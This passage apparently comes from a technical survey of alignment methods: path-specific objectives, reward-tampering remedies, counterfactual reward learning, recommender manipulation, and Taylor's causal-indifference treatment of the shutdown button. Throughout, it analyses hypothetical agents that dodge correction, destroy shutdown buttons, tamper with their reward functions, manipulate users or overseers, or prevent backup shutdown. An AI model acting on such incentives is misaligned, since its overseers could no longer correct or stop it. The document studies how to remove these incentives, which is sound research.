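Under all three defaults, the magazine gains nothing in the calculation by making her more interested in either subject. But under the frozen default, it picks the newsletter she is about to tire of.

Freezing does less damage if the magazine can choose again each week, using a fresh reading of her tastes. It then sends gardening for about two weeks and switches to cooking when her interest in cooking overtakes her interest in gardening. The agent in the barging experiment also used fresh readings. With a default fixed permanently at the person's original position, it would have gone the long way round even when the person was already in the river. The drawback is that fresh readings include any changes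 the agent's earlier actions caused, so each new default starts from a state the agent has already influenced.

### Keeping the assumed value independent of the action

Whichever default the designers choose, the assumed value must not depend on the action they are scoring, even indirectly. If $\bar z$ followed that action exactly, the formula would reduce to the ordinary return. Farquhar and colleagues add that $\bar z$ should not depend on the agent's current policy either. Standard convergence proofs for learning algorithms assume a fixed problem, and a default that depended on the policy would change the problem whenever the agent learned something. Some training methods still draw the default from the agent's own policy.

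Making the assumed value independent of the action on average is also not enough. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) shows why with an agent about to play chess. A coin toss decides which side the agent plays, and it earns a reward if that side wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the rewards but not the sides, so that it is rewarded if its opponent wins. Whether or not it swaps them, the reward is equally likely to be for a white win or a black win, so the action has no effect on the average. But the agent has a strong reason to swap, because it is much easier to lose a game of chess on purpose than to win one.

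Armstrong and colleagues call a process for learning a reward function "unriggable" if the agent can't change the expected result, and "uninfluenceable" if the reward function depends only on facts about the environment that the agent can't control. The chess agent's process is unriggable but not uninfluenceable. A path-specific objective meets the stricter standard of being uninfluenceable because it calculates the default separately for each setting of the random inputs, so for any given result of the coin flip, the assumed reward is the same whatever the agent does.

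### Freezing a model of the user

Several earlier proposals are path-specific objectives with one of these defaults. For example, Everitt and colleagues proposed a recommender that uses a frozen state, in the form of a fixed model of the user's original preferences.

*Discovering Agents* (2022) points out that fixing the model does not guarantee that the recommender ignores its influence on users. The paper tests for goal-directed influence by checking whether a system would settle on a different policy if people responded differently to what it showed them. In the cats-and-pandas example, logs from users who saw only pandas give a click rate of 0.77, because users come to like pandas more as they see them. If seeing pandas did not change users' tastes, the same logs would give 0.4 and the system would show cats. The system's choice therefore depends on how its posts change users' tastes,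 even though the influence diagram contains no path from those changes to its reward.

The diagram misses this because it shows how variables affect one another within a single run of the system. It doesn't show that the rule for the reward, which is the click model, came from data about how people change their minds. *Discovering Agents* concludes that the graphical test for incentives is reliable only if no such dependence links the rules for the variables the agent doesn't choose. The paper also accepts that Everitt and colleagues probably had a cleaner click model in mind, of the kind that Farquhar and colleagues later described, but the diagram looks the same for both models.

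Training the click model on posts that users saw individually would keep the effect of earlier posts out of the model, but a service would have to run an experiment to collect the data. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) suggests instead using a model that assumes posts do not affect one another. This assumption alone seems insufficient. A single click rate for all panda posts already treats the posts as independent, but the estimate of 0.77 from the panda logs still includes the effect of earlier posts.

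The same paper warns about proxies, variables that change together so closely that an incentive to influence one acts as an incentive to influence the other. Suppose the objective ignores a user's anger but counts the hours she spends on the service, and angry users stay longer. A system that tries to increase her hours may then choose much the same posts as one that tries to make her angry.

### Judging the future by the current reward function

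The delicate state can also be the agent's own reward function. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, study an agent that can alter the program that computes its reward. One remedy, which they trace to work by Jürgen Schmidhuber, is for the agent to score every future state with the reward function it has now. At time $k$ it maximizes

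$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\, \Theta_k) \qquad \text{instead of} \qquad \sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\, \Theta_t),$$

where $\Theta_t$ is the reward function installed at time $t$ and $m$ is the last step. The authors call this current-reward-function optimization, and Farquhar and colleagues classify it as a frozen-state default.

One example is a small grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its designers want diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. If the agent walks past the user, the user corrects the mistake. The grid also has two switches that directly change the rewards for rocks and diamonds. An ordinary agent uses the switches to make both valuable and then collects both.

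Scoring the future by the current reward function is not enough to produce the intended behaviour. If the agent foresees that it would stop collecting rocks once corrected, it has a reason to avoid correction, so it keeps away from the user and goes on collecting rocks. The new reward function would change the agent's later actions, and those actions would change the states that the old reward function evaluates. To block this path, the agent must also plan as though its current reward function would guide all its later actions. An agent that does both leaves the switches alone, doesn't avoid the user, and collects diamonds once the user has corrected it.

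Everitt and colleagues show that an agent with the second design has no incentive to influence its reward function if two assumptions hold. The first is that changes to the reward function affect the world only through the agent's actions, and the second is that the reward for a state doesn't depend on which reward function the agent has at that moment. The first assumption would fail if, for example, people could inspect the agent's reward function. The agent might then rewrite it to persuade them that it meant to cooperate. Farquhar and colleagues' general method doesn't need the first assumption, because it also replaces the reward function with its default value wherever that function affects the rest of the world.

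If an agent plans as though its reward function will never change, it accepts corrections but can't prepare for them. For example, it may spend an hour moving rocks that it will later have to move back.

### Asking what the reward would have been

An agent can plan for corrections without trying to steer them if it uses a simulated default policy. Armstrong and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that must maximize a reward written in an envelope. If somebody wrote the reward an hour ago, the agent can't influence it. If the reward is whatever the envelope contains in an hour's time, the agent can write its own. But if the reward is what the envelope would have contained in an hour's time had nobody switched the agent on, the agent gains nothing by writing its own.

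Their construction turns any process $\rho$ for learning a reward function into an uninfluenceable one. For each environment $\mu$ that the agent might be in, they run the default policy $\bar\pi$ and ask which reward function the original process would have produced:

$$P(R \mid \mu) = \sum_{h} P(h \mid \bar\pi, \mu)\, P(R \mid h, \rho).$$

Here $h$ is a complete history of actions and observations. The agent's real actions do not appear in the formula. They can only give the agent evidence about which environment it is in, and therefore about what the default policy would have led to.

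Armstrong and colleagues tested this on a grid of twelve squares, where a child chooses a career by asking a parent. Money lies one step away and gives a banker 10 points, while a stethoscope one step in the other direction gives a doctor 1 point. Every step costs 0.1 points. The father stands one square from the child and the mother two. An ordinary agent adopts the career named by the first parent it asks. If it asks neither, it counts each career at half its value. The default policy is to walk to the mother, so the counterfactual agent pursues whichever career she would name. The experimenters trained each agent 1,000 times.

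| What the parents would say | What the ordinary agent does | Ordinary agent's own score | Ordinary agent's true score | Counterfactual agent's true score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each equally likely to say either, independently | Asks the father and does what he says | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
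| Each equally likely to say either, but they always agree | Asks the father and does what he says | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the ordinary agent walks to the mother for an answer it could already predict, because the reward for being a banker counts in full only after she has spoken. In the second row, it avoids asking because either answer would commit it to the poorly paid career. The counterfactual agent has no reason to do either. But the mother's answer is correct by definition in the true scores, so the counterfactual agent's advantage in the third row comes as much from the choice of default as from the method. If the father's answer had been the correct one, the same agent would have followed the wrong parent.

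Everitt and colleagues call their version of the idea a counterfactual reward function, and it works the same way in the rocks-and-diamonds grid. Their default policy walks to the user and stays there. The agent works out that the user would then have corrected the reward function, and collects diamonds without visiting the user. This works only if the agent has learned how the user makes corrections and the user responds the same way in the real world as in the imagined one.

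Such an agent may disregard a correction that the user makes if the user wouldn't have made it under the default policy. This is a serious drawback because users often notice a mistake only after they see an agent doing something strange. The agent may also have a reason to find out more about what the user would have wanted. This is usually welcome, but Everitt and colleagues point out that the agent could do it by interrogating the user forcefully. They suggest keeping a way to replace the learning process, and designing the agent to plan as though no replacement will happen, so that it has no reason to prevent one.

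Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so the designers have to settle a great deal in advance. Even the rule "do what the mother would have said" requires them to define what counts as asking her.

### Screening what the agent learns from

Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, applied the idea of judging changes by current values to standard reinforcement learning. Their method, MCVL, decides which experiences an agent may learn from. Each experience is a record of a state, an action, the reward and the next state. When the reward in a new record differs noticeably from what the agent's model of rewards predicted, the method takes three steps:

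1. It makes two copies of the agent and gives them the same amount of further training, one with the new record and one without it.
2. It simulates the resulting policies and scores both with the agent's current estimate of return, which stays frozen during the comparison.
3. It admits the record only if the copy that could learn from it scores at least as well as the other copy.

The estimate adds up the predicted rewards over $n$ simulated steps and then adds the agent's learned value for what follows:

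$$\hat G_n = \sum_{t=0}^{n-1} \gamma^t R_\psi(s_t, a_t) + \gamma^n Q_\theta(s_n, a_n),$$

where $R_\psi$ is the model of rewards, $Q_\theta$ is the learned value and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards.

One experiment uses a version of the rocks-and-diamonds grid in which a switch changes the reward for each rock from −1 to 10. An ordinary learner discovers the switch and collects rocks. MCVL starts with experience from a copy of the grid without the switch, so it estimates a negative reward for rocks and rejects the records that would teach the agent to collect them. Across four grid tasks and three simulated robot tasks, with ten runs of each, MCVL performed about as well as a learner trained on the true reward. On the robot tasks, training took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long as for an ordinary learner.

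MCVL needs this initial experience. Without it, MCVL exploited the faulty reward in one of the grid tasks, just as the ordinary learner did. In another task, the agent can put on a bucket that makes every tomato plant look watered, and MCVL worked only when the experimenters gave it a model of the world that was unaffected by the bucket. MCVL also can't reject an exploit to which the estimate already assigns high value. For example, if a boat-racing agent has learned to count bonuses as reward, MCVL can't reject its habit of circling to collect them.

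Like current-reward-function optimization, MCVL uses the agent's present values to judge a change that might replace them. But it compares two learning updates, whereas a path-specific objective compares two actions. MCVL doesn't divide the world into delicate and robust parts, remove arrows from a causal diagram, or guarantee that an incentive has gone. Between checks, the agent pursues ordinary return and keeps updating the estimate with the records that pass. Opryshko and colleagues prove that if the estimate is never wrong by more than $\epsilon$, admitting a record lowers the true return of the forecast policy by at most $2\epsilon$. This limit applies to each record separately, so small losses could still add up over many records.

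One of their comparisons is directly relevant to the frozen-state default. They removed the check and trained the agent on rewards from a model frozen after the initial experience. This agent performed as well as the learner with the true reward in five of the seven tasks. In the other two, its performance collapsed because it learned to exploit errors in the frozen model. Freezing a learned reward model prevents the agent from corrupting it further, but also makes any existing errors permanent.

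### The recommender experiment

Farquhar and colleagues compared their three defaults in a simulated news service. The simulation comes from Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, who built it to study how a recommender can improve its accuracy by changing its users. It has ten types of user and ten types of article. Each user type $x$ has a loyalty $g_x$, which determines how often such users visit, and an interest $W_{x,a}$ in each article type $a$. When the service shows article type $a$ to a user of type $x$, both change:

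$$g_x \leftarrow g_x + 0.03\, W_{x,a}, \qquad W_{x,a} \leftarrow W_{x,a} + 0.003.$$

The simulation then rescales the user type's interests, so when interest in one topic rises, interest in the others falls relative to it. Users therefore return more often to a service that shows them what they like, and they always become more interested in whatever it shows them. In Farquhar and colleagues' version, loyalty rises by 0.03 when a user clicks, which has the same effect on average.

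The recommenders are small neural networks that learn to predict what each type of user will click. This training does not reward a network for making its users easier to predict later. That incentive comes from a second process, population-based training, which runs 20 networks side by side and regularly replaces the worst performers with copies of the best. A network that has made its users more predictable scores well and gets copied. Krueger and colleagues ran 20 trials with this process and 20 without it, and found that users' interests changed faster and further with it. Among networks with the same accuracy, the process produced more change only above 60 per cent accuracy, which suggests that only fairly strong networks could benefit from changing their users.

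Farquhar and colleagues treated interests as delicate and loyalty as robust. They kept the networks' short-sighted training and changed the score that decides which networks get copied. For the frozen default, they calculated that score as if every user still had her original interests. For the simulated policy, they used the interests users would have developed if the service had chosen articles at random. For the drift rule, they assumed that each user's preference for her favourite topic would strengthen slightly at every step. They ran 2,000 steps with each of 100 random seeds.

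All three defaults reduced the drift in users' interests by similar amounts compared with no intervention, with the simulated policy marginally ahead. Accuracy stayed about the same, and each default added less than 15 per cent to the training time. The theory predicts that the defaults will have the same effect on the incentive, because any value that doesn't depend on the agent's action removes it. The results are weaker evidence of how the defaults would compare in practice, because the experimenters knew exactly how their simulated users changed and could use that knowledge to write a suitable drift rule.

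The three defaults did not eliminate the drift. Even a random feed changed people's interests somewhat, because the simulation increases users' interest in anything they see. An accurate recommender changes interests faster because it shows the same topics more often, whether or not it has an incentive to change them. The delicate state in this simulation is therefore not stable, and removing the incentive does not make the service safe.

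Loyalty changed at about the same rate with and without the interventions, as Farquhar and colleagues intended. Krueger and colleagues saw changes in loyalty as part of the problem, because a service can raise its accuracy by driving away users who are hard to predict. In their trials, the audience typically narrowed to a single type of user within a few hundred steps. The path-specific score leaves that incentive in place because the designers classified loyalty as robust. To protect the mix of users as well, they would have to classify loyalty as delicate and choose a default for it.

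### Moving learners between copies of the world

The experiment also included context swapping, Krueger and colleagues' own remedy. This method trains several learners in parallel, each in its own copy of the environment, and moves every learner to a different copy at each step. If a learner gives up reward now to make its users more predictable, the benefit goes to the learner that gets those users next.

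Krueger and colleagues first tried context swapping in a simple game that an agent plays against its own previous move. Cooperating loses the agent half a point now and gains it a full point at the next step. They wanted a short-sighted agent that always defects, but population-based training often produced agents that cooperated. Context swapping reduced cooperation nearly to the level seen in agents trained without population-based training, although with ten learners and very frequent copying, agents still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time.

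It did not work in Farquhar and colleagues' comparison on the recommender simulation. At first it slowed learning, and therefore the drift in users' interests, but later it improved accuracy and the drift increased. They describe it as a restricted form of the simulated-policy default, in which the other copies of the environment stand in for the simulation. It differs from the full default in two ways. A learner eventually returns to a copy it has already influenced, so the incentive weakens but doesn't disappear. The copies also diverge over time, whereas a proper simulation would restart from the real users' current interests at each decision. Krueger and colleagues also thought the method unsuitable here, since the best recommendations for one copy's users may be wrong for another's.

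### Learning how tastes would shift by themselves

In these simulations, the experimenters could calculate what a random feed would do because they had written the rules for how users change. Carroll and colleagues tried to learn those rules from data that a real service would have: the lists of items it showed and the items users picked. They trained a neural network on 7,500 such histories, each ten steps long, to predict a user's next preferences, then used it to simulate how preferences would develop under a recommender that was not in its training data. A simulated-policy default needs this kind of model. The model still requires designers to know how preferences lead to choices, although its predictions remained fairly accurate when the experimenters made that assumption slightly wrong.

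Their natural preference shifts are the changes that users would undergo with a random feed. Ideally, they would like to know how people's tastes would develop if people could see and consider everything available, without a recommender narrowing the choice. A random feed is a practical approximation, but it also changes tastes. In their simulation, it moved users slowly in one direction, while the recommenders trained for engagement moved them in the opposite direction.

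Carroll and colleagues penalize a recommender for causing preference shifts that depart from these natural ones. Their training objective gives equal weight to the engagement that the chosen items would get under users' actual preferences, their initial preferences, and the preferences they would have had with a random feed. The table shows the totals when both training and evaluation used the simulation's true rules.

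| Recommender | Actual preferences | Initial preferences | Random-feed preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-term, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-sighted, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, the long-term recommender earns the most engagement, but its users end up with items that they would not have liked under either of the other sets of preferences. The penalty reduces its engagement by about 30 per cent. The sum favours the penalized recommenders, since it adds up the same three terms that they learned to maximize. The experimenters also built the simulation so that users with certain tastes were more predictable, which meant the long-term recommender could gain by moving users toward those tastes.

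Such a penalty discourages every departure from the listed shifts, including a user's discovery of something she is glad to have found. It also depends on the learned model, as would a path-specific objective with the same random-feed default, and the model's errors were sizable. When Carroll and colleagues used the model to evaluate the unpenalized long-term recommender, it estimated engagement under random-feed preferences at 2.05, when the true figure was −1.09. The model still ranked the penalized recommender above the unpenalized one, but it made the unpenalized one, which had shifted its users most, look much safer than it was.

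## Using the agent's own behaviour as the default

In 2016 Jessica Taylor, working from an idea of Chris Olah's, formalized a rule that takes the default from the agent's own behaviour. Under this rule, an agent maximizes a quantity while ignoring its effect through one channel, such as a shutdown button or the program that computes the agent's reward. The agent calculates as if the channel responded to what it generally does but not to what it does this time.

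Let $A$ be the agent's action, $B$ the channel and $C$ the outcome, with utility $U(C)$. A policy here is a probability distribution over actions. If the agent's actual policy is $d$, a candidate policy $d'$ scores

$$v_d(d') = \sum_b P(B=b \mid A \sim d)\; E\big[U(C) \mid A' \sim d',\, do(B=b)\big].$$

The first factor is the probability that the channel takes the value $b$ when it responds to an action drawn from $d$. The second is the expected utility when the outcome responds to a separate action, drawn from $d'$, with the channel set to $b$. The two draws are independent even if $d$ and $d'$ are the same distribution, so the calculation can combine the outcome of one action with the channel's response to another. Decoupled approval similarly uses two independent draws during training.

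Forcing the channel to $b$ gives a different result from conditioning on $b$. In the discussion of *Double indifference is better indifference*, Taylor describes an agent that receives between one and ten units of resources, all equally likely. It can press a button that changes its goal from paperclips to staples. It then turns each unit into one object. Suppose the score conditions on each position of the button and weights the two equally. The agent does best by pressing the button only when it has ten units. It then averages 10 in the pressed case and 5 in the unpressed case, for a score of 7.5, although it receives only 5.5 units on average. This strategy fails with an intervention, because forcing the button into a position doesn't change how many units the agent received.

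### A policy that is its own best response

The rule counts $d$ as optimal if no other policy scores better against it:

$$v_d(d) \ge v_d(d') \quad \text{for every } d'.$$

$d$ must be a best response to itself. The agent can't just search for the policy with the highest score, because changing its policy also changes the channel's assumed behaviour, which changes the scores of all the alternatives.

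Such a policy always exists if the number of actions is finite, by Kakutani's fixed-point theorem. Each $d$ has a set of best responses, which are the policies that score best against it. This set is never empty, and it contains every mixture of its members, because mixing equally good actions gives an equally good policy. Also, if a sequence of policies approaches a limit, and so do their best responses, then the second limit is a best response to the first. Under these conditions, the theorem guarantees that some policy is a best response to itself.

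The policy may have to be random, for the same reason that players randomize in Matching Pennies, where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) point out in *Reflective Oracles* that two deterministic players who could predict each other perfectly would have no consistent way to play. They define a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs, including programs that can consult it, and sometimes answers at random. A program that asks what it will output and then outputs the opposite contradicts any definite answer, but an oracle that gives each answer half the time is consistent. Taylor's rule can use a finite version of this oracle to find its policy.

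Stuart Armstrong's *Games for factoring out variables* shows that the rule's solutions correspond exactly to the symmetric Nash equilibria of an imaginary game. One player chooses the action that affects the outcome, and the other chooses the action that affects the channel. In a symmetric Nash equilibrium, both players follow the same strategy and neither could do better by changing alone. Some games have several of these equilibria. In a stag hunt, for example, two hunters do best by hunting a stag together, but each should hunt hares if the other does. The rule doesn't determine which solution to use, and Armstrong suggests taking the one with the highest score.

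### The shutdown button

Taylor's main example is an agent that can make paperclips and has a shutdown button. The agent's utility rewards paperclips if the button is unpressed and shutting down if it is pressed. It has four actions:

| Action | Effect on the button | Score if unpressed | Score if pressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down | Stays unpressed | 0 | 10 |
| Press the button, then shut down | Pressed | 0 | 5 |
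| Make ten paperclips | Humans press it | 10 | 0 |
| Destroy the button, then make nine paperclips | Stays unpressed | 9 | 0 |

An ordinary agent accounts for each action's effect on the button, so the four actions are worth 0, 5, 0 and 9, and it destroys the button.

Let $q$ be the assumed probability that the button is pressed. Under Taylor's rule, shutting down scores $10q$ and making ten paperclips scores $10(1-q)$. Pressing the button scores only $5q$ and destroying it only $9(1-q)$, so tampering is never the best choice. If $q$ is below one half, the agent should make ten paperclips, but an agent that always did so would have its button pressed every time, and $q$ would be 1. If $q$ is above one half, the agent should shut down, but then $q$ would be 0. The only consistent solution is to take each action half the time, which makes $q = 0.5$ and gives both actions a score of 5.

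The agent's real score is zero in both cases. When it shuts down, it has made no paperclips and nobody has pressed the button. When it makes paperclips, humans press the button and the paperclips no longer count. The expected score of 5 comes entirely from combinations that never happen, such as making ten paperclips with the button unpressed.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) lists three requirements that the philosopher Elliott Thornley places on such an agent: it should shut down when someone presses the button, it should not try to prevent or cause the pressing, and it should otherwise pursue its goals competently. In this game, Taylor's rule satisfies the second requirement but compromises the third in doing so.

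### An opponent who copies the agent's bit

A smaller game shows this gap between expected and real scores. The agent outputs a 0 or a 1, an opponent sees the bit and copies it, and the agent scores 1 if the two bits differ. They never differ, so its real score is always 0. The opponent's bit is the channel. Under the rule, an agent that usually output 1 would evaluate its options as if the opponent's bit were usually 1, so its best choice would be 0, and vice versa. The only solution is to output each bit half the time, and the agent then expects a score of 0.5.

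The agent loses nothing here, since no policy could have scored above 0. But Armstrong adds a third action and larger payoffs to show that the loss can be as large as we like. Call the actions left, right and centre, and choose any large number $W$. When the channel responds to the same action that the agent takes, left and right each lose $W$ points and centre loses 1. In the imaginary combinations, left paired with right earns $W+1$, and centre paired with either earns 0. The rule again mixes left and right equally, for an expected score of

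$$\tfrac12(W+1) - \tfrac12 W = \tfrac12.$$

If $W$ is 1,000, the agent expects half a point and loses 1,000, when it could have taken the centre action and lost 1.

A commenter objected that two players who really randomized independently would average half a point each, so the mistake was to assume independent randomness where there was none. Armstrong replied that there is only one agent and that the second player is a fiction introduced to remove the channel's influence. His reply seems right for judging the agent's performance, because the channel responds to the action the agent actually took. But the objection does identify the error in the agent's forecast, which is that the agent treats the channel and its own action as independent, even though it has the right probabilities for each.

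### Ten steps with a button

In a longer version of the shutdown game, the agent has ten steps. At each step it can make a paperclip, press the button, destroy the button, or shut down for the rest of the game. Humans press the button once the agent has made eight paperclips, unless it has destroyed the button. The agent can see whether they have pressed it. If nobody ever presses the button, the agent scores one point per paperclip. Otherwise it scores one point for each step it spends shut down.

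Taylor first proposed a policy that makes seven paperclips half the time and eight the other half, and then shuts down. Humans press the button in half of these runs, and the expected score is

$$0.5 \times 7.5 + 0.5 \times 2.5 = 5.$$

This is not a solution, because the policy ignores what the agent can see. The agent would do better to make eight paperclips and then look at the button. If the button is pressed, the agent shuts down for the last two steps and scores 2. If not, it makes two more paperclips and scores 10. With the same even chance of a press, its expected score is 6.

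Armstrong found a policy that survives this check. Let $q$ be the probability that humans press the button after the eighth paperclip. An agent that shuts down at once scores $10q$. One that keeps making paperclips unless it sees a press scores $10(1-q) + 2q$. The two are equal when

$$10q = 10 - 8q, \qquad q = \tfrac{5}{9}.$$

Stopping after any other number of paperclips scores less. The agent therefore sets out to make ten paperclips with probability 5/9 and shuts down immediately with probability 4/9. Because humans press the button in exactly the runs where it makes paperclips, the probability of a press is 5/9, as assumed. The expected score is 50/9, or about 5.6.

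In reality the agent never makes its tenth paperclip. In 5/9 of the runs, humans press the button after the eighth paperclip and the agent shuts down for two steps, scoring 2. In the other 4/9, it shuts down at the start and scores nothing. Its true average is 10/9, or about 1.1, whereas an ordinary agent could destroy the button and score 9. The agent is safer because it leaves the button alone and obeys it, but in 4/9 of the runs it also shuts down when nobody has asked it to.

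### Ignoring the evidence as well as the influence

The rule can hurt performance even when the agent has no influence over the channel. Suppose the agent sees a fair coin tossed and then makes either a paperclip or a staple. Afterwards, the button goes down if the coin landed heads and stays up if it landed tails. A paperclip is worth $\alpha$ if the button goes down, a staple is worth $\beta$ if it stays up, and anything else is worth nothing. The sensible policy is to make a paperclip after heads and a staple after tails.

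Nothing the agent does affects the coin, so the rule gives each position of the button a probability of one half. A candidate policy $\pi'$ scores

$$v_\pi(\pi') = \tfrac12\big(\alpha\, P(\text{paperclip} \mid do(\pi')) + \beta\, P(\text{staple} \mid do(\pi'))\big).$$

The formula no longer depends on the coin. With $\alpha = 3$ and $\beta = 2$, always making paperclips scores 1.5 and following the coin scores 1.25. The agent therefore always makes paperclips and gets 1.5 on average, when following the coin would have given it 2.5. If $\alpha = \beta$, all policies score the same, so the agent may sensibly follow the coin but has no reason to prefer doing so.

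One could reply that the agent is doing what the designers asked. The coin matters only because it moves the button, so an agent told to ignore the effect through the button should ignore the coin too. This describes the rule fairly, but we want more from a solution to the shutdown problem. If humans reach for the button several steps before they press it, perhaps because lightning has struck the agent, we would like the agent to notice and start a safe shutdown before it does further damage. Under Taylor's rule, seeing a hand move towards the button doesn't change the weight the agent gives to a shutdown.

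Taylor's causal indifference, as *Human Control* formulates it, keeps an agent prepared for shutdown. But it gives constant weights to the worlds with and without a shutdown instruction, so the agent doesn't prepare harder when a shutdown is about to happen.

To react to a channel without trying to influence it, an agent has to update its beliefs about the channel on everything it has observed, but ignore the effect of the action it is now choosing. Armstrong suggests a version of this in the discussion of *A brief note on factoring out certain variables*. At each step, the agent takes its past actions and observations as given and predicts the channel as if its next action were random. Once it has done something that might lead humans to press the button, it starts watching the button.

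Taylor replied that the agent might not want to remain this kind of agent. Before the coin toss in the example above, it gives each button position a weight of one half and treats the button as unrelated to the coin. By that measure, always making paperclips scores 1.5 and following the coin scores 1.25. The agent would therefore prefer to commit itself before the toss to making paperclips, whatever the coin shows.

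A path-specific objective of the kind Farquhar and colleagues later defined avoids this conflict because it computes the default separately for each setting of the random inputs. In runs where the coin lands heads, the assumed button goes down, so following the coin scores 2.5 both before and after the toss. The same correction would work with the agent's own policy as the default if the calculation resampled the action but kept the result of the toss. However, the correction requires a model of why the button moves. When a hand reaches for the button, the model has to determine whether the hand would also have reached for it under the default action, which is much harder to know than the result of a coin toss.

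### The link to utility indifference

An older proposal, utility indifference, tries to make an agent neutral about shutdown by compensating it. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagines a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI that turns against humanity. An event $X$, such as a quantum measurement, decides whether the detonator works. For worlds that share the same history up to that event, the method changes the utility of each world $\omega$ in which the explosives go off to

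$$v(\omega) = u(\omega) - U(E_1) + U(E_0),$$

where $U(E_1)$ is the average utility of the worlds with the explosion and $U(E_0)$ that of the worlds without it. If the AI expected 8 points by surviving and 0 by being destroyed, every world with an explosion would gain 8 points. The AI then has nothing to gain by seizing the detonator.

Taylor's *Two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference* expresses both approaches in one formula. An invisible mechanism very occasionally jams the button, and equally rarely presses it. The agent cares only about these rare cases, where force applied to the button makes no difference, so it maximizes

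$$w\,E[U_a \mid do(\text{unpressed})] + (1-w)\,E[U_b \mid do(\text{pressed})],$$

where $U_a$ is its normal goal and $U_b$ is its goal after a press. With $w$ close to 1, this is a form of utility indifference, and the agent plans as though the button will stay up. If $w$ equals the actual probability that the button stays up, given the agent's own policy, it is Taylor's rule. The difference matters for what the agent builds. *Human Control* points out that an agent which plans only for the unpressed case may create other agents that can't be shut down, whereas one that gives weight to both cases has a reason not to.

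The two approaches also share some failures. The agent treats the button's position as unrelated to whether anyone is pushing it, so another agent with ordinary beliefs can offer it bets that it will accept and lose. A more serious problem arises if humans have a second way to stop the agent, such as bombing it if the button fails. The agent plans for worlds in which the button has jammed, and in some of these the humans have just tried to press it and are about to send the bombers. The agent therefore has a reason to prevent the attack, perhaps by manipulating the humans beforehand, even though it no longer has an incentive to interfere with the button.

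Taylor thinks both problems arise because the agent ignores nearly all the situations it is likely to be in. Telling the humans not to use the backup would remove the second problem, but she considers this brittle and unrealistic.

### Compared with an outside default

In *A brief note*, Armstrong instead proposes predicting the channel from a separate, fixed distribution over actions. The agent then has an ordinary maximization problem, with no fixed point to find and no reason to randomize except to break ties.

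Taylor objected that a fixed distribution is a poor guide to what the channel will really do. Suppose the default is to act at random, and humans would never press the button of an agent that did. The agent would be confident that nobody will press its button and would spend no effort checking, even if its actual behaviour alarmed everyone. Under her own rule, the assumed probability of a press matches the real one. In the one-step game, the agent correctly expects a press half the time. With shutting down as a fixed default, it would make ten paperclips every time, wrongly expecting the button to stay up. The better forecast doesn't improve its real score in that game, which is zero either way.

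Using the agent's own behaviour as the default gives a better forecast, but the solution may depend on exact probabilities. In the one-step game, the agent has no preference between its two actions when it takes each half the time, so the score gives it no reason to keep to those probabilities. If it shuts down slightly more often than it makes paperclips, making paperclips becomes the better choice every time. A learner that always switched to the best response to its latest policy would alternate between the two actions for ever. Farquhar and colleagues avoid this difficulty by requiring a default that doesn't depend on the current policy.

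Randomizing also means designers can't predict which action the agent will take, and in both shutdown games one possible result is an agent that does no work. Some newer shutdown proposals also train agents to choose at random in certain situations. Thorstad argues that the technical solutions developed for the shutdown problem greatly reduce performance, and that whether this is worth accepting depends on how much agents would otherwise resist shutdown.

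## Decoupled approval: feedback on an action that was not taken

Taylor's rule uses a hypothetical channel that responds to a second, independent draw from the agent's policy. In decoupled approval, the agent actually makes the second draw. At each step it draws two actions, carries out one, and learns only from an overseer's opinion of the other. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) proposed this training method for agents that can influence every channel through which people might tell them what to do.

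Their main example is a personal assistant that regularly asks its user how satisfied she is. The assistant can raise its ratings by serving her well, but also by making her easier to please or getting her into the habit of giving high marks. Feedback that doesn't come from a person has the same weakness. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a trading firm whose AI finds small changes to the function that computes net profit. The firm thinks it owns a million dollars of assets that would sell for ten dollars. Selling everything at regular intervals would expose the error, but would be expensive.

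### A decision process with corruptible feedback

A standard Markov decision process assumes that the agent always receives the true reward. Kumar and colleagues drop that assumption but still assume that the overseer's feedback is correct when the overseer gives it. This separates tampering from "reward gaming", where an agent exploits a mistake in an unaltered reward function.

Their corrupt-feedback decision process adds three things to the standard model: a set of queries the agent can ask, a set of possible answers, and a corruption function $c$. Each step runs as follows:

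1. In state $S_t$, the agent takes an action $A_t$ and submits a query $K_t$.
2. The overseer's true answer is $D_{t+1} = \delta(S_t, K_t)$, where $\delta$ is the feedback function.
3. The action moves the world to a new state, $S_{t+1}$.
4. The agent receives the answer in a possibly corrupted form,

$$\tilde D_{t+1} = c(S_{t+1}, K_t, D_{t+1}).$$

The corruption depends on the state that follows an action, so the action can distort the next piece of feedback. For an ordinary learner, this is the feedback on that same action.

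The environment fixes the true reward and the corruption function, but the agent's designers choose $\delta$. They might have the overseer send rewards, demonstrate the right action, or comment on actions the agent is only considering. The agent never sees the true reward, which is used only to measure how well the agent did.

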